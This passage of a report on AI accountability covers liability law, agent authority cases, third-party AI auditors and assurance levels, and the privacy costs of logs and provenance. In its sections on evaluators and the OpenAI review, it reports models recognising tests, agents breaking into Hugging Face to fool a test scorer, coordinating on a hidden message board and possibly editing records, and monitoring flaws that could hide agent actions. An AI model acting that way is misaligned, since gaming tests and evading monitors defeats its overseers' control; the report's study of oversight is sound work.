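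Suppose an AI system that controls a home boiler lets the pressure rise too far, and the boiler bursts and ruins the owner's kitchen. Normally the owner would have to prove that the product was defective, which is hard when the manufacturer holds all the data. Under the directive, an owner who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose its relevant evidence. The court can limit the disclosure to protect trade secrets.

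The court must presume that the boiler was defective in any of these situations.

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The owner shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- The owner shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use.

A court must also presume a defect if the owner shows that one is likely but the case is so technical that proving it would be excessively difficult. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, and its best evidence might be a complete log of the boiler's pressure readings and commands.

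The first presumption works well against a manufacturer that has a log and refuses to hand it over. But a manufacturer that never kept one can reply that it has nothing to disclose. The directive's preamble partly closes this loophole by treating a product's lack of legally required logging functions as a breach of safety rules, which also creates a presumption. The AI Act won't require logs from AI in products until August 2028, however, so until then the owner would have to find another law that does.

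The required period for keeping logs can also be shorter than the period for bringing a product liability claim. An injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and the manufacturer usually remains liable for ten years after the product goes on the market. A company that deletes its logs after six months might comply with the AI Act but lose the evidence it needs to defend itself.

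The directive wouldn't help the firm recover its 4,800 euros. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost personal data. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, with similar rules on evidence for negligence claims, but withdrew it in 2025. The firm would have to rely on its contracts and on national law.

American federal courts are more lenient about lost electronic records. If a company loses a log it should have kept for a lawsuit because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it, the judge can order measures to offset the harm to the other side. The judge must find that the company meant to deprive the other side of the log before telling a jury to assume that the log was unfavourable to the company.

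### Who answers when an agent exceeds its authority?

When a human employee exceeds their authority, the employer and the employee may both be liable. An AI agent can't be sued and owns nothing, so a person or company has to bear the loss. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents, and that the AI Act does not assign responsibility when an agent acts outside its mandate. Courts have therefore applied older law.

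The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a Canadian tribunal issued in February 2024. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that customers could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, so the wording was easy to prove.

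In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court ruled on trades made by computer programs. After a fault on Quoine's currency exchange, B2C2's program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, but the court held that it had no right to. To decide whether B2C2 had taken advantage of a mistake, the court examined what the programmer knew when writing the program. That approach suits a program that always gives the same output for the same input. It is harder to apply to an AI agent, which may place an order that nobody foresaw.

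Other cases concern the companies that supply the software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a rejected job applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens applicants, on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, by contrast, the appeals court treated the shopping assistant as the customer's tool. These rulings interpret different laws, and neither sets a general rule about AI agents. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

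These decisions make it unlikely that a firm could avoid responsibility for its agent's actions. If the agent orders 500 boxes of paper instead of 50, and the seller has good reason to trust its orders, a court would probably hold the firm to the purchase. The firm would have a better case if the agent had presented a token with a limit of 50 boxes and the seller had ignored the limit. A visible limit on an agent's delegated authority can therefore affect who pays, as well as what the agent can do.

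The firm would probably still owe the supplier after the misdirected invoice payment. Its ability to recover the money from the bank would depend largely on whether it had authorized the transfer. Under EU payment law, a bank's record that someone used the customer's credentials is not necessarily enough to prove authorization, although business customers can agree to waive that protection.

### Vague duties or fixed technical rules?

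Companies complain that many of these duties are too vague to check. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that CalChamber, a California business group, opposed a new state law on automated employment decisions because of its "undefined standards". The governor signed that law but vetoed a bill on AI in psychotherapy, partly because its definitions were imprecise.

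Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires human overseers to have the "necessary competence, training and authority". IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that companies often point to an organizational chart as proof. It argues that real evidence would show who the reviewer is, what they may decide, when they must intervene and what happened when the system went wrong.

Vague logging rules can also omit the information an investigator most needs. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and oversight. A company that keeps only ordinary logs could reasonably disagree, and an auditor would have no official list of required records to settle the question.

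China's labelling standard is much easier to check. For example, the height of the letters in a picture's visible label must be at least 5 percent of the picture's shortest side. An inspector can measure this, but a user can crop the label out, and a picture that complies may still mislead people once it spreads.

Fixed rules can also become outdated. SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it doesn't cover an equally capable model trained with less computing. When California's legislature amended its transparency law, it similarly found that such laws must be "adaptive and technologically agnostic" because the technology is still developing. The amended law requires hidden marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". This wording avoids tying the law to one kind of watermark, but nobody has defined how difficult removal must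 be. Cropping defeated Meta's detector on more than half of Reuters's test pictures, and a court might have to decide whether such a mark complies.

The EU tries to avoid the problem by putting general duties in the law and leaving the details to standards and codes that experts can update more quickly. The Commission plans to review its labelling code at least every two years. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the coming standards will set out how providers of high-risk systems can comply. But late standards can delay the law itself, as they did in 2026.

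Lawmakers could set more specific requirements for logs without choosing a technology. The AI Act already does this for biometric identification, and the details it lists are unlikely to become outdated soon. A similar minimum for agents could require a record of which agent acted, for whom, who approved the action and what happened. It could also require that an outsider be able to detect later changes to the record, which companies could make possible with hash chains, copies held by a third party or methods developed later.

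## Who verifies AI systems, and what makes a verifier reliable?

The firm in the invoice example can't do most of these checks alone. It can't see the weights of the model behind its payment agent or inspect how the agent's vendor stores its logs. The vendor may show the firm a certificate from an outside auditor. How far the firm should rely on that certificate depends on what the auditor could examine and publish, and on who chose and paid the auditor.

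### What verifiers sell

Some AI verification companies sell tools that produce evidence. Others sell judgements about evidence someone else produced, or a promise to pay if a judgement turns out to be wrong.

| Product | What the buyer gets | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and logging software | Keys, tokens and records for the buyer's own agents | Nobody independent reads the records |
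| A certificate for an agent | A statement that the agent met a published standard | The vendor changes the agent after the test |
| An audit of a company | An opinion on the company's practices and claims | The company hides something from the auditor |
| An evaluation of a model | Test results for dangerous abilities or behaviour | The model behaves differently outside the test |
| Insurance | Money after a covered loss | The loss exceeds the policy's limit, or falls on someone else |

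An evaluator can also decline to give a verdict. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists Claude Opus 4.6 among the models tested, but Apollo gave no formal assessment because the model often recognised that it was being tested, so good behaviour would have proved little.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in the UK that sold AI assurance, meaning checks on whether AI systems are trustworthy. They employed about 12,500 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. But the industry group techUK (2024) reports that only 84 of the 524 specialised in assurance, while 225 were AI developers. Much of the £1.01 billion therefore came from companies that also make AI systems.

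Forecasts are less reliable. The government expects the British market to reach £18.8 billion by 2035, but only if barriers to the use of AI fall. Deloitte, which sells advice to insurers, forecast in 2024 that AI insurance premiums worldwide could reach about $4.7 billion a year by 2032.

The British roadmap also covers how buyers could recognise a good verifier. The government could certify individual verifiers, the procedures they follow, or the firms that employ them. It chose to start with individuals because technical standards are still developing, and certifying a procedure might imply agreement that doesn't exist. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, BCS, the professional body for computing, was leading this work by June 2026. An £11 million fund is meant to support new methods of assurance.

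Professional certification could protect the finance officer's firm from an incompetent auditor, but it would do less to protect the firm from an auditor who has a reason to be lenient because they need the vendor's business next year.

### Certificates and insurance for agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, combines several of these products. It wrote AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that covers areas including security, safety, reliability and privacy. An approved auditor reviews the vendor's controls, and testers try to make the agent misbehave. The certificate lasts a year, with new tests every quarter, and can help the vendor get insurance against the agent's mistakes.

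To test a payment agent, testers might plant false bank details in 200 invoices and count how many payments go to the wrong account. A good result would be useful evidence about the agent they tested, but weaker evidence about the same agent after the vendor rewrote its instructions or the firm connected it to a new tool. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* argues that evaluation has to be continuous for this reason.

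Insurance gives the verifier a financial reason to be careful, because an insurer that accepts a dangerous AI agent has to pay for the damage. As a precedent, American fire insurers supported Underwriters Laboratories, founded in 1894, which tested electrical goods that might start fires.

An insurer has a financial interest only in the losses it covers, though. If a policy pays up to 1 million euros and an agent does 50 million euros of damage, the insurer has no financial reason to worry about the other 49 million. It also pays nothing if nobody can trace the damage to the agent. And insurers set prices from past losses, but agents have only a short loss record.

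Some insurers would rather not cover AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) urges governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for such exclusions, so that companies know what their policies cover. Two of the paper's many co-authors work for AIUC, which stands to gain from a clearer market.

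### AVERI's assurance levels

An AI audit can consist of three weeks of prompting a model or several years of work inside a company. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote stricter audits. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit can tell how much to rely on it.

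| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can do | When feasible (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Test several versions of one system and read selected documents | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Repeat some of the company's own tests, see training and test logs, interview staff | By mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Examine any model, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Perhaps early 2027 |
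| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Make surprise inspections and test chips for tampering, using several independent teams | Perhaps late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, so a company could pass while hiding an entire model. At AAL-2, the auditor can notice carelessness, such as a skipped safety test, and can check that the audited model is the one the public uses. Only AAL-4 is meant to rule out serious deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for makers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies.

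They also want auditors to examine whole companies, because a model can pass its tests even when the company running it is unsafe. If a company protects its public service well but stores the model's weights carelessly, a thief could steal them and run the model without the service's protections. An audit of the public service alone would miss this risk.

### Verifiers inside AI companies

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working inside the company. They have company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV. OpenAI followed in November with four "embedded assessors". The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, also calls for outside auditors.

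| Arrangement | Access | Power to publish | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute | Donors pay METR; AI companies give it free use of their models |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Different for each, within an agreed scope | Publication after OpenAI redacts confidential information; further limits for some | METR takes no fee; terms for the others not reported |
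| Auditors under the Accord | For each company and its auditor to agree | Reports go to a committee of the company's board | The company hires the auditor |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but the terms the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* are much narrower.

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are studying whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice.
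- METR is examining one large training run, with a second project still under discussion.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

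None of the four is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, thezvi points out.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the Nightingale group that traced the RubyGems attack, objects that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal chat system and that only two of the four seem able to interview staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with employees who aren't on an approved list. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's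 parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

Apollo is also restricted in what it may repeat. If an engineer mentions over lunch that a team switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that information is missing, though not what happened to the monitor.

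Anthropic gives METR more access and more freedom to publish, but Anthropic still chose METR as the verifier. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval before it publishes. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the six METR employees can't share their work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but prevents those colleagues from checking the team's judgement.

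Commercial ties can also affect a verifier's reliability. Apollo Research became a company in January 2026 and develops a tool for monitoring agents, so it may have an interest in finding existing monitors inadequate. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial relationships and that people wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry.

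The Accord leaves nearly all of this open. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The Accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company could also decide how long its auditor has to do the work. The Accord is voluntary, although President Trump called it morally binding (Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI describes its four assessments as support for its commitments under the Accord.

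### Six days inside OpenAI

The outside review of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows what a verifier can do with moderate access. OpenAI asked for the review, and two METR employees and one from the non-profit Redwood Research spent six days at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their review in unusual detail.

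OpenAI first gave the reviewers about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. The reviewers noted the gaps and asked for more, and OpenAI invited them back twice. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on a hidden message board.

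The reviewers then tested whether the set was complete. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this they estimated that agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. This method is much better than accepting the client's word, and any auditor can use it when two records cover the same events.

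The access also let them correct the public account of the attack. The transcripts indicated that the agents could already produce the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the software that scored the test. Many people had assumed that the agents attacked to get the answers.

But OpenAI set the limits of the review. It chose the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation, its plans for fixing the problems, and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

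The choice of dates also weakened the evidence about the attack itself. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the message board, so they could have edited the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. METR thinks such edits are unlikely but could not rule them out, because it had no transcripts from that later break-in.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the reviewers gave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the reviewers sometimes took a long time to notice. One agent described a malicious code change without making clear that it was deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lying by the agents but is not confident that it would have noticed any.

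A client can influence a verifier without paying a fee. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI and depended on the company for access. To their credit, the reviewers disclose that they knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions.

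OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says the text notes any omission important to its conclusions. In a separate pilot that summer, METR and Redwood found several flaws in OpenAI's monitoring, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary, in which the reviewers could not reveal what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its live safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this.

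### What made pollution auditors truthful

The best evidence on auditors' honesty comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year randomised trial with 473 plants and published it in 2013.

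Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as dust and soot. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59 percent. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit.

For about half of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers changed the auditors' working conditions.

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
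2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, so a plant could not reward a good result.
3. They sent other engineers to repeat a random 20 percent of the measurements.
4. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the pollution limit. The plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Gujarat later adopted random assignment of auditors across the state.

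Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Applying its results to AI also calls for caution. A second engineer can measure a chimney's true emissions, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is deceptive. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and few organisations can evaluate them, so random assignment of auditors would change little for those models. Random assignment would work better for ordinary products such as payment agents, which have many vendors and need less specialised auditors.

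Paying evaluators from a central fund is easier to copy. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, starting with money from their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. No single company could then threaten to stop paying an evaluator that criticised it. But if the Forum also chose the evaluators, all of them would depend on the companies as a group. METR avoids company money by relying on donations. It reports raising commitments of about $71 million in six months, but few verifiers could expect to raise that much.

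Repeat measurements could also work for AI. An evaluator could save the exact model, prompts and settings, and a second team could rerun a random sample of the tests.

### New York's missing audits

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain hiring software to get an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. In a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these summaries and found 18.

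The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own software does. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no published audit uses no such software, has concluded that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring the law.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17. The agency relied mainly on complaints, but it had received only two in two years, and the city's hotline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls.

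This evidence concerns AI audits directly, so in that respect it applies better here than the pollution trial, but it covers whether audits happen and reach the public, not whether they are accurate. A rejected job applicant is unlikely to know software was involved, just as Services Australia did not know that an agent had entered its Medicare portal. A system that relies on victims' complaints will therefore miss most problems. The Accord has a similar weakness, since the companies' own boards are supposed to review compliance.

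### When a verifier fails

DigiNotar was a small Dutch company that issued certificates for websites. In the summer of 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google. DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the one for Google and told neither the public nor the browser makers about the break-in. In late August a Gmail user in Iran reported a security warning. Investigators later found that the false Google certificate had been sent to about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, which probably allowed someone to read those users' email.

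Google was not DigiNotar's customer, but browsers accepted certificates for any site from any approved issuer, so one weak issuer endangered every site. When browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, its genuine certificates stopped working too, including those of Dutch government sites. The company went bankrupt in September. It had passed its outside audits, yet investigators found weak passwords and servers without antivirus software.

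The same thing could happen to any issuer of agent IDs whose certificates every bank accepts. An intruder in the issuer's systems could create an ID for the finance officer's agent without accessing the firm's computers. Banks could reduce the risk by accepting each issuer only for a named group of customers and by requiring public logs like those for website certificates.

An audit opinion is less dangerous in this way, because a false report on one AI company doesn't let anyone impersonate another. But a verifier that works inside several companies holds secrets from all of them, which makes it a target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

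### Competition or public oversight

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that the government set the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of unauthorized payments, and license private verifiers that show they can achieve those results. Each AI company would have to hire a licensed verifier but could choose which one. The early 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have given developers certified by such bodies some protection from lawsuits.

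The argument for competition among private verifiers is that they can pay for scarce experts and change their methods quickly. A rule may be out of date within months, while a verifier that finds a cheaper way to test agents has a reason to use it immediately. Having several verifiers also makes it less likely that one verifier's mistake will affect the whole industry.

Verifiers may compete for clients by being lenient. Gujarat's plants could choose among many auditors, and the auditors gave them false readings. A verifier's good reputation protects buyers only if someone eventually discovers its bad audits, which may take years when failures are rare or hidden. Legal protection for certified companies would make a lenient verifier even more attractive.

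Brundage and colleagues therefore want a public "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that the United States created in 2002 to oversee company auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed with accounts that its auditor had approved. This body could withdraw a verifier's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Governments have also begun to agree on methods. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) covers the work of third-party evaluators. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the EU, Britain, Japan and the United States.

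A public body can also fail, as New York's did. It may lack skilled staff, or a government that wants its AI industry to grow may discourage it from being strict. Still, the pollution trial suggests that a public body could improve private audits without conducting them. It could let verifiers compete on method and price for a place on an approved list, then assign them to clients itself and pay them from a common fund.

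The body could also repeat one in five audits, chosen at random. If an auditor wrongly passed ten clients, the body would then have an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of repeating at least one of those audits.

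## What do verification and record-keeping cost in privacy and open access?

To repeat an audit of the firm's payment agent, a second auditor has to read the agent's log. Besides payments, the log may contain an employee's question about sick pay, a supplier's secret discount and a clerk's private phone number.

### The order to keep deleted chats

In January 2025, Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep every conversation for the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers had brought against it. But on 13 May she ordered the company to preserve all output it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

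The publishers argued that people who use ChatGPT to read articles without paying are more likely to delete their chats. In its objection, OpenAI (2025) replied that the publishers had no evidence for this. It added that people ask ChatGPT about a relative's illness, their household budget and their employer's trade secrets, and that it had promised to purge deleted chats within 30 days. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order to preserve user data in June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

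Lightcap (2025) explains in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* that the order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and most developers, but not large organisations on the Enterprise plan or business customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing anything. The order ended on 26 September 2025, but in October OpenAI still held some data from April to September, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

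The publishers also asked to read 120 million chats and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, but OpenAI then proposed to hand over only the chats in that sample that involved the publishers' articles. In January 2026 Stein ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that Stein considered users protected by the sample's limited size, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the material.

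The commentary *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* disputes that removing such details keeps chats private, and an older case supports the objection. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches with numbers in place of users' names, and New York Times reporters identified a woman in Georgia from her searches.

Removing more details from records protects people better but can make the records useless as evidence. According to the publishers' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026* (2026), OpenAI's first version of the sample had 19 billion redactions, or more than 1,000 per conversation. Wang called it "unusable", and OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions in January.

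The motion also alleges that OpenAI kept deleting chats despite the order, and that it had long possessed 78 million conversations already stripped of identifying details. Moreno (2026) reports in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* that OpenAI denies violating the order. Its spokesperson accused the Times of trying to invade the privacy of people uninvolved in the case, according to AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). Even if the allegations are true and OpenAI used privacy as an excuse, its users still have an interest in who reads their chats.

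A provider that keeps no records has none to hand over, but it also can't search for a rogue agent the way OpenAI searched its records after the RubyGems attack. A business customer that keeps its own log can limit what each reader sees. *Mandato* stores hashes of sensitive values and lets the customer disclose the values later. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts each entry with a separate key, so an auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand gets only three keys. It also leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly for privacy, although Bengio and colleagues recommend logging it.

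The separate keys protect the other 997 entries from a curious auditor, but less well from a court. The software derives all the keys for a batch of entries from one batch key, so anyone who obtains that key by court order can read the whole batch. The same risk applies to a provider that stores its models' outputs to recognise AI-written text later.

### Erasing an entry from a permanent log

Suppose a clinic's agent books a blood test, and the log entry contains the patient's date of birth and the type of test. A year later the patient asks the clinic to erase the entry, and the GDPR often gives her the right to have it erased.

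If the permanent log contains only a hash of the entry, the clinic can delete the text from an ordinary database without breaking the hash chain.

But a hash of guessable data can reveal the data. Suppose someone with a copy of the log knows the standard wording of such entries and lacks only the date of birth and the type of test. A century has about 36,500 dates, so with 50 possible tests there are about 1.8 million combinations. A laptop can hash them all within seconds, and the combination whose hash matches the log is almost certainly the patient's.

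A salt prevents this. The clinic generates a long random number, hashes it together with the text, and stores the number beside the text:

*h* = *H*(*salt*, *text*).

Once the clinic has deleted both the text and the salt, nobody can test a guess about the text without also guessing the salt, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values if it consists of 256 random bits. With some cryptographic commitments, every possible text fits the stored value equally well, so even unlimited computing power could not recover the entry.

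The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has issued final guidelines on blockchains, which are shared logs that are very hard to change. The EDPB (2026) still counts salted hashes and encrypted text as personal data. It rejects technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the law, and warns that a company that has not planned for erasure may have to delete an entire blockchain. The law firm Slaughter and May objects in *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* that the guidelines miss a chance to clarify when hashing or encryption makes data anonymous.

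Encryption offers another way to erase an entry. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks agents' tool calls. The gateway encrypts the contents of its log and clears them on request, leaving the hash chain intact. If copies remain in backups that are hard to reach, a firm can instead destroy the key. This works only if no other copy of the key exists, the software can't compute it again, and nobody later breaks the encryption. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, the software can recompute each entry's key from a master key, so the clinic would also have to delete the encrypted text.

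After the erasure, the clinic can no longer prove which test its agent booked. A dishonest firm could also fake an erasure request to remove an embarrassing entry, so an auditor should ask for evidence of the request, which the firm can keep without the erased details. The right to erasure has exceptions, such as for records that a law requires or that a firm needs for a legal claim, so our firm could usually keep its payment record for as long as bookkeeping law requires.

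The EDPB recommends other tools where a company doesn't need a blockchain's strong protection against changes. *Agent Flight Recorder* uses a public blockchain, but it similarly considers a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits and reserves the blockchain for parties that have not agreed on a neutral record-keeper.

### What a signed photo can reveal

In December 2012 the magazine *Vice* published a photo of the software entrepreneur John McAfee, who was hiding from the Belizean police. Readers found coordinates in the image file that placed him in Guatemala. McAfee claimed that he had faked the coordinates, then admitted that he was there. If the camera had signed the coordinates, readers would have had little reason to believe his first story.

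The C2PA standard makes a photo's location and the photographer's name optional. An editor can also remove many of the statements that a camera has already signed. The camera's signature covers a list of the statements' hashes, so it stays valid when the editor deletes the location. The editor's new record must show that something was removed. A salt is useful here too, because without one, someone could work out the deleted location by hashing likely locations and comparing the results with the list.

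A photo's provenance record may contain a small preview of an earlier version, so a photographer who crops out a witness's face has to check that the preview does not still show it. If a camera signs every photo with the same certificate, the police could match an anonymous protest photo to a holiday photo that the camera's owner posted under their own name. Google's Pixel 10 phone avoids this by using a new key and certificate for each picture.

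Deleting the whole record may not help if the picture also has a watermark that leads to a stored copy of the record. The photographer would have to make sure that the copy contains nothing dangerous, or turn off both the record and the watermark before taking the picture.

Critics worry most about pressure to disclose. WITNESS, an organisation that helps people film human rights abuses, has argued that provenance should show how a picture was made without requiring the maker's identity. An optional name field offers little protection if a government makes it compulsory, or if viewers dismiss every picture without a complete record. People who film abuses by their own government have the most reason to leave details out, and that government has an interest in calling their footage fake.

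A newspaper can help protect privacy by checking the full record privately and publishing a copy under its own signature. Readers then have to trust the newspaper instead of the camera. *VerITAS* (2024), by Trisha Datta, Binyi Chen and Dan Boneh, reduces the need for that trust by using a zero-knowledge proof to show that a published picture is, for example, a cropped version of a signed original, without revealing the original. The proof can't hide details that are still visible in the published picture, such as a street sign.

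### Who decides which agents may enter

The network company Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, keeps a list of bots it has verified. In August 2025 it accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to read sites that had forbidden them, and removed Perplexity from the list. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had attributed another company's traffic to it, and had confused an assistant fetching a page for a user with a crawler collecting pages in bulk.

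Cloudflare argues that sites need to know which bots are visiting because each request costs the site money, and AI systems may use its articles without sending it readers. Blocking a network address can shut out innocent people who share it. Signed web requests let a site admit an honest agent and block an abusive one without affecting anyone else at the same address.

*The Web Does Not Need Gatekeepers*, an essay that circulated among developers in August 2025, objected to giving one company this role. In the dispute with Perplexity, Cloudflare gathered the evidence, judged it and carried out the penalty. Perplexity could respond publicly, but a student with a research crawler, or a blind person whose open model reads websites aloud from a home computer, might have no company to register and no one to appeal to.

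The Web Bot Auth design allows several registries, and a site can check an agent's signature without using any of them. But if most sites keep one network company's default setting, the other registries will make little difference. Published admission rules and a right of appeal would limit that company's power. Sites could also give unregistered agents slower access instead of blocking them.

### Proving one fact without giving a name

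Often a site only needs to know that a real person is behind an agent, so that one operator can't send a million agents. A blind signature can prove this without revealing who the person is. David Chaum invented the method in the early 1980s, and Privacy Pass, an IETF standard from 2024, uses a version of it.

In this simplified example, an issuer has checked that the user is a real person. All calculations keep only the remainder after dividing by 33. The issuer signs a number by raising it to the 7th power and keeps the exponent, 7, secret. Anyone can check a signature by raising it to the 3rd power and seeing whether the result is the original number.

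1. The user's device picks a serial number, 5, and a random disguise, 2. It multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, which leaves 7, and sends 7 to the issuer.
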